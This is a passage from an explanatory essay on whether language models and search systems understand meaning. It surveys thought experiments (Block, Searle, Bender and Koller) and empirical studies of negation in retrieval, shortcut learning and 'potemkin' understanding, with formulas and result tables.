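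Compression rules out a full lookup table in a language model, but not a partial one. Block suggests that a small set of stored conversations, plus a few ELIZA-like tricks, might do as well on the Turing test as most people, who get bored, misread questions and complain about the test. A language model could likewise have stored its answers to common questions and work out the others. Evidence from inside the network can help show whether it stored a given answer or worked it out.

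### Searle's Chinese room

While Block's argument concerns one very stupid program, John Searle wanted a conclusion about all programs. He argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands, and used Roger Schank's work at Yale as his example. Schank's programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

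Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The argument is:

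1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A person could follow any such rules by hand, and would then be doing everything that the computer does in running the program.
3. That person could give perfect Chinese answers without understanding any Chinese.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, to produce understanding.

According to the best-known objection, the systems reply, the man understands nothing, but he is only one component of a whole that does understand. That whole also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

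Defenders of the systems reply can say that the memorised program is a second system within the man, separate from the one that speaks English. Searle replies that the two are nothing alike, because the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He also objects that defenders of the reply assume what they should prove. If input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, he argues, his stomach might count as understanding too.

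Searle is right that good answers don't prove that the second system exists. But his answer assumes that the man would know about any understanding that came from following the memorised rules. Suppose someone asks him in English what the story was about, and he has no idea. Asked in Chinese, he writes a perfect summary, with good answers about what would have happened if the burger had been edible. The two sides disagree about which of these responses shows what "he" understands, so memorising the rules doesn't settle the dispute.

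The picture of a man with a rule book also makes the job seem smaller than it is. A model that uses all of its trillion weights needs roughly two trillion additions and multiplications to produce one token. At one operation a second, the man would spend more than 60,000 years on the first token of his answer. Searle only needs the task to be possible in principle, but few people have reliable intuitions about what such a process would understand.

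Schank's Yale colleagues preferred the robot reply, which puts the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply has already given up the claim that handling symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he hands back happen to move the arms. He has more symbols to handle, but he still doesn't know what any of them mean.

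Searle argues that even simulating a Chinese speaker's brain wouldn't produce understanding. He imagines a man who opens and closes valves on a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse, until the Chinese answers come out. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firing but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

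Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He even allows that things with a different chemistry might understand. But he never specifies a test for the causal powers that a brain has and a program lacks. He stipulates that the man in the room answers perfectly, so no question put through the door could reveal the difference.

### The octopus and the island

The room contains complete rules that somebody wrote. A language model has to learn its rules from text, and Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, ask whether text contains enough to learn meaning from. They start from definitions. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate:

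$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, so M contains pairs such as the words "Open the window!" and the speaker's wish for an open window. To understand an expression is to get from the words to the intent. This is narrower than grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another. The argument then runs:

1. Meaning connects words to something outside language.
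2. A system trained only to predict text receives only form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to work out the connection.
4. So such a system can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say about similar messages. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice.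 Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail the Turing test at this point if A survived to judge its reply.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable advice about bears, partly because people have written a good deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two islanders' small talk to learn from. Bender and Koller say that the quantity of text makes no difference, because people constantly have new things to say and a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this applies only to a system like Block's table. A system that learns general patterns can answer messages it has never seen, and the size of the table suggests that language models must do so to some extent. Those patterns may not amount to meaning, but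 limited memory doesn't imply the failure that Bender and Koller expected.

Bender and Koller's programming example makes it easier to judge the claim that form carries too little information. Suppose a model trains on a huge amount of Java code but never sees what any program does when it runs, and then has to give a program's output. Bender and Koller think this is impossible, because nothing in the training data connects the code to its effects. Colleagues objected that real code often comes with tests that list inputs and expected outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning from these tests if its developers had built in a way to recognise and interpret them, but they count this as extra information beyond pure form.

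Researchers had trained translation systems on separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller concede that accurate translation wouldn't require understanding either language if these systems ever became as accurate as systems trained on pairs. Translation would then be a very useful skill that a system could have without understanding, so success at it would not count against their argument.

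Other critics reject the claim that meaning must connect to something outside language. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. "Unicorn" refers to nothing, yet people know that a unicorn has one horn and would need a large stable. A model could plausibly learn relations like these from text. On this view, the octopus might know a fair amount about coconuts, including that they grow on palms and are hard to open, without being able to recognize one.

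Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make a different objection in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on a philosophical tradition in which a word's reference depends on its history of use rather than on what each speaker knows. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because he learned the word from a community that uses it for those trees. The words in a language model's training text have such a history too. If a model counts as taking part in the community's use of the word "warfarin", then its word refers to the blood thinner even if the model has no direct connection to the drug.

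On this view, a system needs very little to refer to something, and perhaps too little. A student who has only heard the word "warfarin" can also refer to the drug, but he doesn't know enough to give advice about it. The relations between concepts that Piantadosi and Hill describe are closer to the understanding a pharmacist needs, but a system has to get those relations right, and we can find out whether it does by testing it.

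### Symbol grounding, images and actions

Connecting words to the things they stand for is called symbol grounding. Bender and Koller take the problem from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner can never connect a word to the thing it stands for, such as a horse.

"Climbing towards NLU" cites studies of children to support the need for grounding. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from recordings. Toddlers learned a new word when they and the speaker were paying attention to the same object, but not when the speaker stood behind a screen. These findings about how people learn are weak evidence about a system that learns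 by other means, from text containing far more words than any child hears.

Pictures help a system learn meaning only if something links them to words. Bender and Koller imagine a system trained on English text and a large set of uncaptioned photographs. It must then count the jumping dogs in a picture, but nothing in its training data shows which shapes the word "dog" refers to. With captions, it could learn the link. Bender and Koller call training on images or interaction "an exciting avenue of research" and accept that a system might learn meaning to the extent that such data reflect what speakers intend.

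Their conclusion therefore covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Many current models also train on images, on people's ratings of their answers and on problems where a program checks the result, so the strict argument no longer applies to them. It may still apply to particular topics. A captioned photograph connects "warfarin" with the look of a tablet but not with bleeding. When a model runs code it has written, it gets feedback from the thing the code is about, but the equivalent feedback for drug advice would be what later happened to the patient.

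Training on images and actions weakens the octopus argument but not the Chinese room argument. Searle would still deny that the system understands, because the images also reach it as numbers, like the camera signals in his robot.

### Parrots, libraries and librarians

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues used the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that works as the octopus does, combining pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Turing had earlier compared a student who learns by rote to a parrot, but he thought an examiner could detect such a student. The newer term describes how a system produces text and includes no test for understanding, so people can keep applying it to a model however well the model answers.

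If language models supply no meaning, the meaning of their sentences must come from somewhere else. One answer is that a language model resembles a library, which passes on a great deal of knowledge without having any beliefs, and whose texts mean what their authors meant. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examined this idea in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). New sentences don't refute it, because a new combination of old words could still get its meaning from the people who used those words before.

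Lederman and Mahowald find new names harder to explain than words whose meaning a model could borrow from earlier use. Suppose a user describes a knot that nobody has named and asks for a name. The model suggests "heron hitch" and explains when the heron hitch slips. No author has ever used those words for that knot, so the model has no earlier use to borrow from. A librarian could name the knot because she can intend a word to stand for it. Lederman and Mahowald think such cases give some evidence that models have intentions of a limited kind, at least for philosophers who hold that a system has beliefs and intentions when assuming it has them explains its behaviour well.

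The library's defenders can answer that the user supplied the intention by describing the knot and accepting the name. This answer works for a conversation with an attentive user, but less well when one program passes the model's text to another and nobody reads the name until later.

A ranked list of search results resembles a library because every page has an author who meant something by it. The comparison fits answers written by a language model less well. Xu and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews sometimes contain claims that the cited pages don't support. The words in such a claim come from earlier writing, but the claim itself may have no author. Calling the model a library makes the claim sound better sourced than it is, and calling it a librarian suggests that someone checked it.

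### Is "mere mimicry" a fair complaint?

Some commentators, including Gilestro, object that people apply the standard of "mere mimicry" selectively. Children learn to talk largely by copying, students repeat their textbooks, and a junior doctor may recite a guideline without knowing the trials behind it. People seldom take such imitation as proof that a person understands nothing, but they do when a machine does something similar.

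The complaint is fair against anyone who demands proof of an inner life from machines but takes it for granted in people. Searle responded to an early version of it, the "other minds" reply, according to which behaviour is our only evidence that other people understand anything. He said his question was what people attribute to one another when they say someone understands, not how they know it. That may be right, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular system understands.

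Using different standards can also be reasonable, because a fluent explanation is weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a student. Judging both by their success on new cases would be fairer, and some students would do badly.

### What the arguments establish

Block's argument is the most secure of the four. It shows that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, since a system could reply sensibly to everything by lookup, but it doesn't show that any existing system works that way. Searle's conclusion would cover every program, but it depends on a judgement about the man in the room that his opponents don't share. Turing offers a reasonable policy for handling good answers, and Block and Searle can both accept that such answers are evidence of understanding.

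None of these thought experiments shows how often a system will be wrong. Block assumes that his table's replies are sensible, and Searle assumes that his answers pass for a native speaker's. A reply about painkillers and blood thinners could meet either standard and still be wrong. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail eventually, but they don't estimate how often or identify which questions it will get wrong. A model that lacks meaning in their sense could still make fewer mistakes on drug questions than one that has it.

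## Search rankings that match words and miss meaning

Unlike the thought experiments, tests of search ranking produce error rates. Researchers take two passages with nearly the same words but opposite meanings, ask a question that only one of them answers, and count how often a system ranks that one first. The result depends heavily on how the system compares a question with a passage.

### Scoring shared words

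BM25, a formula that Stephen Robertson and colleagues published in the 1990s, is a standard way to score documents by the words they share with a query. It adds up one number for each query word w:

$$\text{BM25}(D,Q)=\sum_{w\in Q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_w\,(k_1+1)}{f_w+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

N is the number of documents in the collection, n_w is the number that contain the word w, and f_w is the number of times w occurs in document D. |D| is the document's length, and L is the average length. The settings k₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. The first factor gives rare words more weight. The second rises by less with each additional mention and is lower for long documents.

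Suppose a collection has a million pages, of which 1,000 contain "warfarin", 10,000 contain "painkiller" and 200,000 contain "safe". The first factor is 6.91 for "warfarin", 4.61 for "painkiller" and 1.61 for "safe". On a page of average length, the second factor is 1 for one mention, 1.375 for two and 1.57 for three. If such a page contains "warfarin" three times, "painkiller" twice and "safe" once, it scores 10.85 + 6.33 + 1.61, or about 18.8.

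That page could have the title "Painkillers that are not safe with warfarin" or "Painkillers that are safe with warfarin". If the engine drops "not" as a stop word, both versions score 18.8. Keeping "not" hardly helps, because if 600,000 pages contain it, one mention adds only 0.5 to the score, wherever it appears, and one more "safe" on the wrong page can make up the difference.

### Comparing embeddings

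Embeddings help with synonyms, but small differences in wording can disappear. Many systems compare a query q and a document d by cosine similarity, which is the sum of products from the first section divided by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the earlier invented example, the drug question was (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and the hospital leaflet was (0.8, 0.9, 0.0), so their cosine is 0.990. A copy of the leaflet with one "not" missing might well get almost the same embedding, say (0.81, 0.89, 0.02), and a cosine of 0.992. The dangerous copy would then rank first, and it would probably also rank first for the opposite question, which has nearly the same embedding.

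A bi-encoder computes separate embeddings for the query and the document. Because it embeds documents in advance, the same few hundred or few thousand numbers have to represent a document for every query. ColBERT, a "late interaction" system, keeps one embedding for each token. It pairs each query token with the most similar document token and adds up the similarities.

A cross-encoder puts the query and the document through the network together, so the "not" in a question can affect how the network processes the word "safe" in the document. However, the system can't compute anything about the pair in advance, so scoring a million pages would take a million runs for every question. Search systems therefore tend to fetch a shortlist with BM25 or a bi-encoder, then reorder it with a slower model, a step called reranking.

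### Two passages and one negation

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested all these designs on 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that differ by a negation. In one pair, the first paragraph says that steel alloys replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that they replaced it throughout the Americas. Crowdworkers wrote a query for each paragraph. For this pair, they asked which countries did not replace nickel and which did.

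A system ranks both paragraphs for both queries and gets credit only if both rankings are right. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time (½ × ½). A system that ignores the negation scores zero, because it puts the same paragraph first for both queries and so gets one right and one wrong. If the researchers had marked each query separately, this system would have scored 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

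van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, got almost the same scores for most of the original systems and added newer ones. These included language models that receive the paragraphs and write out an order for them.

| Type of system | Tested in 2023 | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25) | 2% | none |
| Word weights from a neural network (SPLADE) | 8–9% | 10% |
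| Bi-encoders | 7–11% | 7–39% |
| Late interaction (ColBERT) | 13–20% | none |
| Cross-encoders | 22–51% | 32–65% |
| Language models that order a list | none | 11–77% |

The 2 percent score for word counts means little, because the crowdworkers were not allowed to use any word that appeared in only one of the two paragraphs. The bi-encoder scores are more informative. Weller and colleagues found that the two paragraphs in a pair had nearly identical embeddings. In every ColBERT example they inspected, the matching step ignored the negation words.

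Reading the query and document together helps, but training also seems to matter. Among the 2023 cross-encoders, those trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another generally beat those trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with little negation. In 2025 a cross-encoder from Jina scored 65 percent, ahead of a model ten times its size. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that it had more or better training data on negation.

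The best score, 77.3 percent, came from o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. GPT-4o scored 70.1 percent. Much stronger models exist by late 2026, so 77 percent is not an upper limit. It is also unclear how far that score was below human performance. The human score of 100 percent comes from three people who ranked ten pairs, and someone who gets 74 percent of pairs right would still get ten out of ten about one time in twenty. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini wrote a similar test, and human annotators got only about 66 percent of its pairs right. Models probably lose some points on such tests because of flaws in the tests.

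Training on NevIR's own examples raised scores a lot, to about 50 percent for a bi-encoder and more than 70 percent for a cross-encoder. van den Elsen and colleagues then tested the trained systems on ExcluIR, a set of queries that exclude something, such as which flowers other than tulips grow in the Netherlands. Only the cross-encoder improved on these. The other designs' gains on NevIR look like surface competence, because what they learned from its examples did not carry over to a different way of saying "not". The bi-encoder also got worse at ordinary searches, where it stopped matching names exactly and ranked pages about other famous people higher.

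*Preference Is Not Position*, a preprint by undergraduates at Anhui University of Technology (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested search on the NevIR passages within a collection of about 2,000. A search combining BM25, embeddings and learned word weights got 10.8 percent of pairs right. Reordering its top 20 results with a cross-encoder raised the figure to 43.4 percent, and reordering them with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open language model, raised it to 59.0 percent. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because here the search first had to find the passages among others.

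Qwen graded each passage from 0 to 4, with 4 for a passage that explicitly meets every condition in the query. For about a fifth of the queries, it gave a 4 to both the right passage and its near-opposite. Bian and colleagues also show that a good score on pairs can be misleading. One ranker that they trained only on pairs put the right passage ahead of its opposite 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the original mixture. But it ranked the right passage 92nd on average, while the mixture ranked it 4th.

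### Short pages, early answers and repeated names

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, looked for other cues that raise a document's score without making it a better answer. They used a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts and the sentences that state them. For each cue they took 250 questions and built two documents per question. Both contained the answer, and they differed in one respect:

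- For length, one document was the answer sentence alone and the other added the rest of the article.
- For position, the answer sentence came first or last.
- For repetition, two further sentences either repeated the name in the question or didn't.
- For literal matching, the document used the same form of the name as the question or a different one, as with "US" and "United States".

A retriever that responded only to the answer would score both documents about equally. The researchers measured departures from this with a t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, chance alone seldom produces a value above 1.97 or below -1.97. An exact match of a short name gave 14.4 for one retriever and 16.6 for another. These values show that the effect was very consistent, though not that it was large. Short length, early position and literal matching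 had the most consistent effects, and repetition had a weaker one. Most of the retrievers did score a document higher when it contained the answer, but this effect was often less consistent than the effects of these irrelevant cues.

The researchers then paired a document that had the cues but no answer with one that contained the answer. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's name twice and added that it had received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 questions, the eight systems scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 8.0 percent of cases.

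Few real pages look like either of these documents, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary searches fail. On a standard test with 2.7 million passages, one of the same retrievers, Dragon-RoBERTa, placed about 75 percent of the right passages in its top ten. When it had to choose between these two kinds of document, it chose correctly 0.8 percent of the time. Its success on the standard test must depend partly on cues that usually accompany a good answer but that someone promoting a page can easily fake.

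Fayyaz and colleagues also had language models answer questions using the documents. GPT-4o was right 93.6 percent of the time when given the document that contained the answer. With the misleading one, it did slightly worse than with no document at all, partly because it sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the answer. The researchers then added a false sentence to the misleading document, in this case naming Electronic Arts as the publisher. The retrievers ranked this version above the document with the true answer every time, and answers based on it were 34 percent less accurate than answers given with no document.

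The prompt had told GPT-4o to answer from the document, so this doesn't show that it was fooled. A newer model might question a suspicious page, but it can't use a good page that the retriever didn't return. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues report in *Masking or Mitigating?* that having a language model rewrite the query before the search cut these biases by 54 percent overall, although the method still failed in some conditions.

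### Limits that come from geometry

Some bad rankings have nothing to do with understanding. Orion Weller, who led the NevIR work, later studied how many different sets of results embeddings can produce at all. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that a system can return every possible set of k documents from a collection of n only if

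$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

where d is the number of numbers in an embedding and 2γ is the smallest gap in score between a wanted and an unwanted document. The left side counts the sets that someone might want. Two queries that want different sets must put some pair of documents in opposite orders, each time by at least the gap. This forces the two query embeddings to lie at least 2γ apart, and there is only room for so many points at that distance from one another.

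For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, returning every possible pair of documents requires at least 12 numbers per embedding, and returning every possible set of 1,000 documents requires at least 3,296. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers. But users will only ever want a tiny fraction of these sets, and the theorem doesn't identify which sets a given system will miss.

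To test the limit, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two right answers. The embedding models rarely got even 20 percent of the right descriptions into their top 100 results. BM25 scored almost perfectly because it in effect has a separate dimension for every word.

BM25 can succeed at this task without understanding what apples are, and the embedding models' failure doesn't show that they lack this understanding. In a version with 46 descriptions, replacing the liked things with synonyms lowered BM25's score by more than 89 percent and one embedding model's score by 39 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them together with all 46 original descriptions.

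The geometric limits of embeddings don't fully explain why embedding models fail on LIMIT. If a program sets the numbers directly to fit the answers, twelve per text are enough for the small version, yet models with up to 4,096 numbers per text still failed on it.

It explains none of the failures on the original NevIR test. With only two passages, one number per text is enough: one passage gets +1, the other gets −1, and each query gets the sign of its right answer. The embeddings therefore have plenty of room for the negation, and some already reflect it slightly. *NSFL* (2026) doubled each passage's score for the negated query and subtracted its score for the query without the negation. If the right passage scores 0.80 without the "not" and 0.84 with it, and the wrong one scores 0.86 both times, the wrong passage wins at first, but the correction puts the right one ahead by 0.88 to 0.86.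 This raised the share of correct pairs by 19 to 25 percentage points. The correction works only when the system has both versions of the query, but it shows that the embeddings contained a difference too small to change the ordinary ranking.

### When shared words are enough

A defender of simple ranking can reply that most searches don't require an engine to understand meaning. Someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website, and a combination of matching words and popularity will find it. Links and clicks come from people who have judged the page, so an engine that counts them benefits from their understanding without understanding the page itself.

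Simple methods can even handle negation in a narrow field. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) searched biomedical papers for evidence that supports or contradicts a claim. Of the systems it compared, BM25 with a rule-based filter for negated terms had the best overall balance. A much more complex embedding-based system did far worse at finding contradictions.

Negation may also be rare in searches, though it is hard to tell whether this is because people seldom need it. Weller and colleagues suggest that users avoid it because they have learned that it gives poor results. If so, records of past searches make engines look better than they are, because the records leave out many questions that people gave up asking.

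Ranking results in the wrong order does limited harm when someone reads them. In the mixed search that Bian and colleagues tested, the right passage and its near-opposite each ranked about fourth on average, so a reader who went through the first few results would often see both and could choose between them.

This defence is weaker when the engine picks out the text for the reader. Weller and colleagues reproduce a Google result for someone asking what to do after a seizure. It listed steps such as holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The steps came from a University of Utah page that gave them as things not to do. The search had found a good page, and anyone who opened it would have seen the warning. The university later reworded the page to avoid negation words.

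## Tests that separate understanding from correct answers

NevIR exposed retrievers' mistakes by changing a detail that mattered while keeping almost every word the same. Researchers test language models in much the same way. A model can score high on an ordinary exam by understanding the subject or by using a shortcut, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

### How a shortcut passes a test

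Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 pairs of drugs, 50 dangerous and 50 safe. Warfarin appears in 48 of the dangerous pairs and 2 of the safe ones. A model that answers "dangerous" whenever a pair includes warfarin, and "safe" otherwise, scores 96 percent. Training can easily produce such a model, since it favors any cue that lowers the penalty for wrong answers. Testing on held-back examples from the same source doesn't reveal the problem, because warfarin predicts danger in those too. But if warfarin appears in half of the dangerous pairs and half of the safe ones, the same model scores 50 percent.

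To find shortcuts, experimenters change a test, sometimes by only a few words, so that the suspected cue no longer leads to the right answer. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered a well-known type of story about false beliefs. In the story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label, but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model gave the same answer, even though she could now see the popcorn.

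Other tests change the numbers in a problem. A team at Apple built *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by turning school maths problems into templates, so that they could swap names and quantities while keeping the reasoning the same. Many models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though the strongest lost very little. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores more. In a problem about counting kiwis, some models subtracted five when the text mentioned that five of the kiwis were smaller than average.

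Another test is to reverse a fact. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 by having it name the parents of celebrities, and then the celebrity children of those parents. It got 79 percent of the first set right and 33 percent of the second. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, failed to name her son. Models could reverse a fact when the prompt contained it, so the failure seems to be in recalling facts more than in reasoning about them.

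A lower score on an altered test can be a sign of a shortcut, but the new version may also be harder, as it is when the altered numbers are bigger. Giving both versions to people is a good way to check this, but many studies don't do it.

### HANS and the Winograd schemas

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. In the usual training data, it normally does when all its words appear in the first. The paper's test, HANS, includes cases where this cue fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it.

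BERT was right about 84 percent of the time on the standard test. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the cue gave the correct answer, and much worse than random guessing when it didn't. A model that was just guessing would have been wrong about half the time, so BERT's errors are good evidence that it relied on the cue. Adding similar sentences to the training data removed most of the errors. The network could evidently tell the two kinds of sentence apart, but little in the original data required it to.

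Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, and tried to design them so that a system couldn't pass by using shortcuts. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the system has to identify what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Every other word stays the same, so a system can't get both answers right by relying only on cues in those words. The designers expected that it would need to know something about objects and containers.

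By 2019 language models were getting more than 90 percent of the schemas right. Researchers then found that some of the questions were easier than intended. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators," a model can pick the lions as "they" just because "lion" and "predator" often occur together. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Davis and Morgenstern helped write, did not treat the result as proof of common sense. That was reasonable given the flaws, but it also illustrates the asymmetry in Mitchell and Krakauer's position. Researchers had said in advance that the test required understanding, then lowered their opinion of the test when models passed it.

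### Keystones and potemkins

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked why a short exam shows that a person understands a concept, even though nobody can check every possible use of it. They argue that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, and a few good questions can rule them all out.

The paper makes this precise. Take a concept such as the haiku, and let 𝒳 be the set of all texts that are relevant to it, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

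$$f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$$

that gives each text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set 𝓕ₕ contains every interpretation that a person might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

So a person who gets every item in S right must have the correct interpretation, f\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every item in S right but its interpretation differs from f\* on some other text. Each text it gets wrong is called a potemkin, after the fake villages of the same name.

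Suppose everyone believes one of three things about haikus: that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, that they have 5, 8 and 5, or that any three-line poem qualifies. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then enough to tell who has the correct view, because only those people will say no. A model might also say no, yet accept a limerick as a haiku, which no person with any of these three views would do.

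Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. A slightly weaker condition would be enough, namely that models can misunderstand a concept only in ways that people can. People take even this weaker condition for granted when they generalise from a chatbot's good answers as they would from a colleague's.

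### The potemkin experiment

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone. Each model defined all 32 concepts, and 94.2 percent of the 224 definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts by judging whether an example fitted, writing an example under certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit.

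The potemkin rate measures how often a model failed at these tasks when it had defined the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. These figures are easy to misread because they are on different scales. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 mean "no better than chance":

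$$\text{potemkin rate}=2\times(1-\text{accuracy})$$

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5 percent of the answers were wrong. The researchers did not double the rates for generating and editing, so 40 percent of the answers in those tasks were wrong. The models made fewer errors in classifying than in the other two tasks, even though classifying looks like their weakest task in the published table.

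The table below converts all the results to percentages of wrong answers. Its last two columns come from automated tests, which also included two small reasoning models from OpenAI.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Disagreed with own example | Misgraded own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 | 41 |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 23 |
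| Gemini-2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 | 25 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 | 41 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8 | 33 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 1.5 | 33 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 | 11 | 31 |

GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then failed to give a possible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct. In another case, it explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

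### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might fail these tasks because it has a consistent but slightly wrong idea of the concept, like a person who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or because it has no stable idea of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each one was an example. If a model had a consistent misconception, its answers in the two steps would agree. They conflicted in 32 percent of cases for GPT-4o and 1.5 percent for o3-mini.

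These results don't fit the paper's formal definitions very well. An interpretation always classifies a given text the same way, so a model that calls a text an example when writing it and a non-example when judging it has no single interpretation to compare with f\*. The finding is still interesting, because someone who asks GPT-4o for an example of a slant rhyme will want to know that it might reject the same example a minute later.

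The other test needed no human marking. A model answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If it was right, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also wrote subtly wrong answers and graded those, so a model that approved everything would score no better than chance. In the paper's example, a model is told that one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly says that the two people are third cousins, then marks that answer wrong.

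Overall, 31 percent of the grades differed from the expected grade. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on potemkins. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer misunderstood the concept either when answering or when grading, and that the test misses cases where the model wrongly approves a bad answer. This assumes that every unexpected grade comes from misunderstanding the concept. An arithmetic slip would also count, as would an intentionally wrong answer that happened to come out right. The keystone is also very weak here, because one correct answer to a multiple-choice question, which can often be guessed, isn't enough to show understanding.

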